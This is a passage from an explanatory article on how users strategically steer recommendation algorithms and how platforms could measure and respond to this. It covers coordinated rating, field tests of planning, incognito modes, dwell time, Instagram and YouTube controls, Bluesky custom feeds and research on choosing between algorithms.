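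In this example, the tactic works with 9 to 82 helpers. With fewer, the boost is too weak. With more, so many people have rated both films highly that the pattern separating the two audiences falls below the threshold again, and the platform goes back to recommending the popular film to everyone. The general theorem guarantees success only under a stricter condition, which is easier to meet if the helpers have different favourites. When that condition holds, the boosted item's fans and all majority users get their favourites.

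How much the platform gains depends on what it measures. The total for how much people like their recommendations rises from 100 to 104, while engagement, which in the model is the sum of all ratings, rises from 104 to 124. But engagement would rise even if the tactic failed, so a company that judged success by engagement would not notice the failure. If all 100 fans of the popular film joined in, engagement would reach 184, but the niche film's fans would still get the wrong film.

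The model doesn't include the time helpers spend on things they don't enjoy. It doesn't depend on helpers' motives, and Fedorova and colleagues suggest that later work could study bots that try to influence other people's feeds.

Their simulation with Goodreads data assumed a very large movement of 80% of the readers interested in the most popular books. The researchers added interactions with ten less popular authors to these readers' records, then trained a recommender on the edited data. For one author, the number of interested test readers who got the right recommendation rose from 2 out of 21 to all 21. Because retraining takes a lot of computation, they didn't test smaller groups, so the simulation doesn't show what a movement of realistic size could achieve.

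### How a platform could measure planning

Cen and colleagues proved that a platform can draw badly wrong conclusions about strategic users from its logs, but a proof can't establish how often this happens. No published field study appears to have measured how much users plan their behaviour on a working platform, or the prediction errors that result, though a large platform could measure both.

To measure planning, a platform could truthfully tell a random group of users that nothing they do in the next few days will change their recommendations. Their viewing history would stay visible as usual, so they would have no new reason to feel unobserved. A second group's feed would also stop learning from them, but they would receive an unrelated message of similar length. Both groups would see the same kinds of items and differ mainly in what they expected a click to do. If the informed group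 clicked on more cat videos, users had probably been avoiding them to keep them out of future recommendations.

Even a small effect would be detectable. For an 80% chance of detecting a change in the click rate from 10% to 10.2%, a standard rule of thumb requires

$$\frac{16 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.002^2} = 360{,}000$$

recommendations per group. At 400 recommendations a day, 900 people would produce that many in one day. The platform would need several times more people in practice, because one person's clicks resemble each other, but this is still a small test for a service with millions of users.

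Measuring prediction errors would take longer. Analysts would first use the old logs to predict the click rate under a new algorithm. The platform would then run the new algorithm for several months with two random groups, and tell only one of them which signals it uses. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Prediction from the old logs | 7.5% |
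| New algorithm, users not told | 7.3% |
| New algorithm, users told | 6.9% |

The error of 0.2 percentage points in the uninformed group could come from changing tastes, a poor model or planning by users who worked out the change for themselves. The further 0.4 points would come from how people responded to the information. That figure would probably overstate the effect of planning in ordinary use, since few users learn exactly which signals an algorithm uses.

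The error would matter only if it changed the company's decision. If the old algorithm's click rate was 6%, switching would be right in every case. If it was 7.1%, a company relying on the logs would switch, even though this would lower the click rate among informed users.

Each group would also need its own copy of the model, trained only on that group's data. Otherwise the informed users' behaviour would affect the other group's recommendations, and the difference between the groups would look smaller than it was. Luo and colleagues warn that this may have happened in the sleep campaign.

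## Can platforms measure preference better?

If a platform ran these tests and found that its users plan ahead, it would know that its logs were misleading, but it still wouldn't know what its users like. It could try to infer the tastes behind planned behaviour, give users less reason to plan, ask them what they want, or let them choose the algorithm.

### Treating behaviour as a message

The naive platform in the model by Haupt and colleagues mistakes planned behaviour for taste. They compare it with a sophisticated platform, which expects users to plan. Before committing to a policy, the sophisticated platform works out how each kind of user would respond to the options, then picks the one with the best results. They prove (Theorem 4.1) that users' average payoff is then at least as high as in a naive platform equilibrium. This is because the sophisticated platform could always copy the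 naive one's policy, and users would respond in the same way, so it will pick a different policy only if that policy is at least as good.

The gain can be large. In the earlier example, minority users avoid mainstream content that they like, and the average payoff is 1.80 if they make up 43.5% of users. A platform that understood why they avoid it could raise the average to 2.45 by showing mainstream content to everyone who consumed neither group's content.

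But the platform can do this only if it knows how tastes are distributed, which it can't learn from the records. Minority users who really disliked mainstream content and behaved naively would leave the same records. The new policy would lower their payoff from 2.10 to 0.78 and the overall average to 1.74. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that few platforms have much data unaffected by planning. Their theorem also concerns the average, so it doesn't rule out losses for a particular group.

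They link their model to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework for machines that learn what a person wants by watching her. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for the goals that best explain a person's actions, and assumes that she acts only to achieve them. In the cooperative version, the person and the machine share a goal that only she knows, so she may choose a less useful action because it teaches the machine more. For example, someone showing a robot how to tidy her kitchen might put away one cup, one plate and one pan. A robot that treats this as ordinary tidying might infer that she wants the other cups left out, while one that treats it as a demonstration would learn where everything goes.

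A listener who gives a thumbs-up to a mediocre punk song because she wants more punk is also teaching. A platform that expected this could add punk to her feed without concluding that she loved the song. But people teach differently, and while a robot can adapt to one owner, a platform has to interpret millions of users, some of whom aren't trying to teach it anything. The cooperative framework also assumes a shared goal, but Haupt and colleagues note that platforms' objectives often diverge from users' interests. A user may regret teaching a platform what tempts her if the platform profits from temptation.

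### An algorithm that users can trust

Cen and colleagues would prefer to give users no reason to plan, which would make their behaviour look naive without any correction. Let $\bar U(q)$ be a user's long-run payoff per round if she follows the rule $q$, assuming the worst when several user models survive. Let $q^*$ be the rule a strategic user would choose. The algorithm is $\kappa$-trustworthy for her if

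$$\bar U(q^*) \le \bar U(q^{\text{naive}}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar U(q^{\text{naive}}) \ge \kappa.$$

This means she gains nothing by planning, and naive behaviour gives her at least $\kappa$. The minimum matters because a terrible algorithm can also make planning pointless. Cen and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends only videos everyone dislikes. A user can only ignore them, whether or not she plans ahead.

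The horror fan from the earlier example, who likes eight horror films and two comedies, shows how much the guarantee can vary.

| What the platform does | Payoff if naive | Best payoff from planning | Trustworthy for her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses among three crude user models | 0.50 | 0.79 | No |
| Ignores clicks and shows every film equally | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes, for $\kappa$ up to 0.50 |
| Adds a model that matches her tastes exactly | 0.99 | 0.99 | Yes, for $\kappa$ up to 0.99 |

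A platform can therefore become trustworthy by not learning about the user, but then she gets nothing from personalisation. The exact model is much better for her, though it doesn't help a user with different exceptions. Cen and colleagues accept that an algorithm may be trustworthy for one person and not for another. This makes trustworthiness hard to check across millions of people whose payoffs the platform can't observe.

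Their definition also deliberately leaves out how users perceive the platform. This omission is serious because people plan according to what they believe. In the music-player experiment, even people who expected no recommendations rated more songs after reading that likes counted. A platform could remove every reason to plan and still collect planned behaviour from users who hadn't noticed the change or didn't believe it.

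Even with a trustworthy algorithm, a platform could not always predict how users would respond to a different one. Its logs would show how users behave when they have no reason to plan. If a new algorithm gave them a reason, they would behave differently, and predictions based on the old logs would again be misleading.

### Promises, weights and first impressions

Haupt and colleagues suggest more specific remedies, including an automatic incognito mode, in which the platform promises that watching certain types of content won't affect a user's recommendations. If it promises to ignore mainstream viewing, minority users can watch the mainstream content they like, which is worth 0.3 to each of them during the cold start.

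But according to Haupt and colleagues, the platform also loses evidence, so later recommendations may get worse. In their example, this depends on exactly what the platform promises to ignore. The table uses the same 43.5% minority.

| What the platform does with mainstream viewing | Minority user's payoff | Majority user's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it to classify users | 2.10 | 1.57 |
| Ignores it for each user, but counts overall popularity | 2.40 | 2.49 |
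| Keeps no record of it | 1.08 | 2.63 |

If the platform still counts overall popularity, it learns that everyone likes mainstream content and can show it to anyone it can't classify. Under the stricter privacy promise, the platform keeps no record, so it never learns this and shows those users majority content instead, leaving the minority much worse off.

Haupt and colleagues also argue that such promises can't create new, worse equilibria, because they only take options away from the platform. This isn't true in general, since the platform may lose the option that would have improved a bad outcome. For instance, if it promised to ignore majority content, it could no longer recognise majority users. Those users would get 2.43, compared with 2.49 when everyone consumes honestly and the platform can use all the records.

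Another remedy is to give minorities extra weight, for example by training the model on duplicate copies of their records. Suppose the minority makes up 5% of users, but the platform treats it as 15%. The platform then shows mainstream content instead of majority content to users it can't classify. Each minority user's payoff rises from 1.08 to 2.40, while each majority user's falls from 2.63 to 2.49. The overall average falls from 2.56 to 2.49, so the case for this remedy is more about fairness than total benefit. The platform also has to know whose records to duplicate, which is hardest to work out for the users it understands least.

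The platform could also redesign the cold start. Content that everyone likes is more pleasant but reveals less about a user's tastes than content that divides people. Suppose the platform drops mainstream content from the cold start, splits those slots equally between the other two types, and later shows mainstream content to anyone it can't classify. Majority users benefit only if the future counts for more than about 12 items. Minority users lose 0.15 however long the future is, because they like mainstream content as much as their own group's and so gain nothing from being recognised.

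### Does a like need interpreting?

Haupt and colleagues say that platforms can use explicit feedback without accounting for strategic behaviour, because a user who gives feedback by pressing a button doesn't have to choose between content she likes now and better recommendations later.

Yet in the music-player study by Cen and colleagues, some participants said they had "liked" songs they didn't much enjoy because they wanted more of the genre. Similarly, one of Haupt and colleagues' respondents reported "liking" animal videos and comedy on TikTok to get away from darker content for a while.

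The two claims are compatible if the platform treats a like as a request for similar content instead of a rating. Buttons should also make viewing records a more accurate measure of preference, because people who can use them to steer their recommendations have less reason to skip things they enjoy.

Even when a like is treated as a request, it needs some interpretation. Suppose punk makes up 5% of a listener's recommendations and she wants 20%. She will press like on every punk song until the share reaches 20%, and then she may stop, although her taste hasn't changed. Her likes depend on what the algorithm already shows her, which violates exogeneity.

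The same problem can affect a setting where she enters the share she wants. If the present share is 5% and the platform moves only halfway towards the requested one, an honest request for 20% gets her 12.5%. To get 20%, she would have to ask for 35%. Users have no reason to exaggerate only if the platform delivers what they ask for, so asking them works best when the system is already fairly trustworthy.

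### Why hidden signals stop working

If users have started giving likes strategically, a platform might switch to a signal they don't know it uses, such as dwell time. This works at first because a user who thinks the platform ignores dwell time has no reason to adjust it. Suppose she gets the most out of a video by watching for 40 seconds, and watching for $b$ seconds reduces her utility by $(b-40)^2/200$. She watches for 40 seconds, and the platform learns how long she prefers to watch.

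Then she finds out that dwell time counts, and she expects each extra second to lower the value of her future feed by 0.1. She now minimises

$$\frac{(b-40)^2}{200} + 0.1\,b,$$

which gives $b = 30$. The platform sees a viewer who has lost a quarter of her interest, though her enjoyment of the video hasn't changed. If each second mattered only a tenth as much, she would leave after 39 seconds, so the signal would still be nearly accurate.

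Dwell time may therefore remain useful if each second has little influence. In the music-player experiment, people who read that listening time counted did not significantly change their average listening time. But keeping secret which signals count does not correct for impulsive behaviour, and the secrecy is unlikely to last. X has published its weight for dwell time, and users can notice what fills their feeds. Cen and colleagues warn that repeatedly switching signals leads to a cat-and-mouse game that erodes trust.

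### Controls that people forget

Major platforms have started to let people adjust their recommendations more directly. In June 2026, Instagram extended its "Your Algorithm" feature to the main feed. It lets people choose topics they are interested in, based on their activity in the app (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). Choosing a topic is a clearer request than liking a post. However, if the suggested topics come from past activity, they may repeat the platform's earlier mistakes. For example, someone who has carefully avoided cat videos might never see "cats" on the list.

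Topics also can't express everything people want. For example, the feature can't give people more posts from accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). Later that month, Instagram began testing shortcuts for adjusting recommendations while browsing (Mangalam, 2026, *Instagram is testing a more convenient way to tune recommendations*). The shortcuts should make adjustments easier, but the tests still leave out some of users' biggest requests (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*).

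Effort matters because people tend to neglect controls outside the feed. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested Compass, a browser extension that puts the controls inside YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. A user writes a preference in plain language, such as "scientific fun facts", and marks it "See More" or "Avoid". A language model expands it into a list of relevant kinds of content. As she scrolls, Compass prompts her about videos that might or might not match. If she dislikes a video game clip, Compass may suggest a new preference to avoid video games.

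Compass then adjusts the feed in the background. If fewer than 6% of the videos over 48 hours match a "See More" preference, it searches for matching videos, then plays and likes them in another tab so that YouTube will recommend more like them. If that doesn't work, it inserts matching videos directly into the feed. It also removes videos that match an "Avoid" preference before she sees them.

In a ten-day field study, eight people used Compass and seven used a simpler version with a separate settings page. The simpler version adjusted the feed once for each new preference, and users then had to press a button to repeat the adjustment.

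| Result | Compass | Separate settings |
|---|---|---|
| Refinements to preferences, per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of feed matching "See More" preferences | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on matching videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Rounds of simulated viewing, per person | 21.5 | 5.9 |

All four differences are statistically significant. The seven people with separate settings made only one refinement between them, and one person forgot the system existed, describing it as "out of sight, out of mind". Compass users made 92 refinements, 73 of them directly in the feed. This is decent evidence that people will say more about what they want if they can do it while scrolling.

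The study is weaker evidence that reflection improved users' feeds. Compass also ran more simulated viewing and inserted 107 videos directly, and Barua and colleagues attribute the better match largely to the simulation. The feeds did not differ significantly in the amount of unwanted content. Compass users felt more in control, but they didn't rate their time as significantly better spent. There were also few participants, mostly young and recruited through personal connections, and they used the system on computers, while most people watch short videos on phones.

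Compass also creates a new problem for anyone who reads behaviour as preference, because it is in effect an automated strategic user that leaves YouTube with records of views and likes for videos nobody watched. These records may show what a person wants on reflection better than her own clicks do, but they would mislead anyone using them to predict how long she would watch. If many people used such tools, they could behave strategically with almost no effort. A platform could avoid the problem of misleading records by offering equally effective controls of its own.

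### Feeds that other people build

Another way to reduce effort is to let one person design a feed that thousands can use. Since 2023, the social network Bluesky has let anyone create a custom feed, usually by choosing keywords that select posts, and other users can subscribe to it. In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) analysed 88,302 of these feeds and interviewed 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-building tools.

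Most Bluesky feeds have hardly any audience. Bluesky doesn't reveal who views or subscribes to a feed, so Zhou and colleagues counted the people who had liked it. About 44% of feeds had no likes. Among the rest, the median was three likes, and only 0.2% had more than 1,000. In 78.8% of all feeds, nobody who had liked the feed had also liked any of its recent posts.

The feeds had about 1.3 million likes, so at most about 4% of the 33 million accounts in the dataset had liked one. The audience may be larger, since people can use a feed without liking it.

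Many people made feeds just for themselves, so a small median audience isn't necessarily a failure. The most popular feed had more than 50,000 likes, so one creator's work can save many others from building their own. But the creators are mostly unpaid hobbyists, some of whom pay for servers themselves. They get little feedback and lack Bluesky's detailed data on user behaviour. Many rely on keyword rules, which can find posts about gardening but can't identify the ones a particular gardener would enjoy.

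A subscription is still useful evidence of preference. A person who opens a gardening feed has stated what she wants before seeing any posts, so impulse has had less chance to influence her choice. She can also choose a feed to suit her mood, which a platform would otherwise have to guess.

### Can people tell a better algorithm from a biased one?

Cen and colleagues also recommend offering several algorithms. They argue that this guarantees each user a long-run payoff at least as high as she would get from one algorithm, because she can ignore those that don't suit her. But the guarantee holds only if she can tell which one is best for her.

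Schleef (2026) tested this ability in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, using lotteries instead of films or songs. Each lottery paid \$0, \$5 or \$10 with stated probabilities. Schleef first measured each person's attitude to risk, which gave a direct estimate of how much each lottery was worth to them. One algorithm ranked lotteries by this value. The other also favoured lotteries that were cheap for the imaginary platform to provide. The 284 people in the analysis made ten choices with each algorithm, knowing them only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2".

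The biased algorithm lowered the expected value of people's choices by about \$0.70 per round. People picked the top-ranked lottery 21% of the time with the biased algorithm and 45% with the other, so they didn't follow the rankings blindly. But this difference could have come from people just comparing the lotteries on each list, without noticing that one algorithm was generally better.

Each person then received \$1 that they could spend to change their odds of getting each algorithm for ten more rounds. The odds started at 50–50, and each percentage point cost two cents. On average, people paid \$0.14 towards the better algorithm, raising its chance to 57%. How much a person paid was almost unrelated to how much they had gained from the better algorithm. Schleef concludes that offering people a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect them.

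The prices make this conclusion less secure. Spending the whole dollar raised the chance of getting the better algorithm by 50 percentage points. That algorithm was worth an average of \$0.70 more per round, and only one of the last ten rounds could count towards a bonus, so the expected return on the dollar was about \$0.35. Schleef calculates that every participant would have maximised their earnings by paying nothing. Even people who knew which algorithm was better should have kept their money, unless the better algorithm saved them effort, and participants took about equally long to choose with both.

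A low payment therefore doesn't show that someone couldn't tell the algorithms apart. The positive average suggests that, as a group, people tended to favour the better algorithm. But many paid when they shouldn't have, and the amounts didn't match how much they gained, which fits Schleef's view that they were making a coarse judgement. A free choice between the two algorithms for the last ten rounds would have tested more directly whether people could tell them apart.

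The choice could be easier or harder on a real platform. People would learn more from a label such as "newest posts first" than from "Algorithm 1", and they would have months to compare the feeds. But the lotteries displayed their exact odds, while nobody knows in advance how much they will enjoy a video. People might also choose the feed that tempts them most, particularly if they can switch with a single swipe.

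Letting people choose an algorithm wouldn't stop them from clicking strategically to shape later recommendations, as long as the algorithm kept learning from their clicks. It would also make it harder for the platform to compare feeds. If people who dislike arguments move to a calmer feed, each feed's logs will cover a different group, and the platform can't assume that one group would behave like the other if they swapped feeds.
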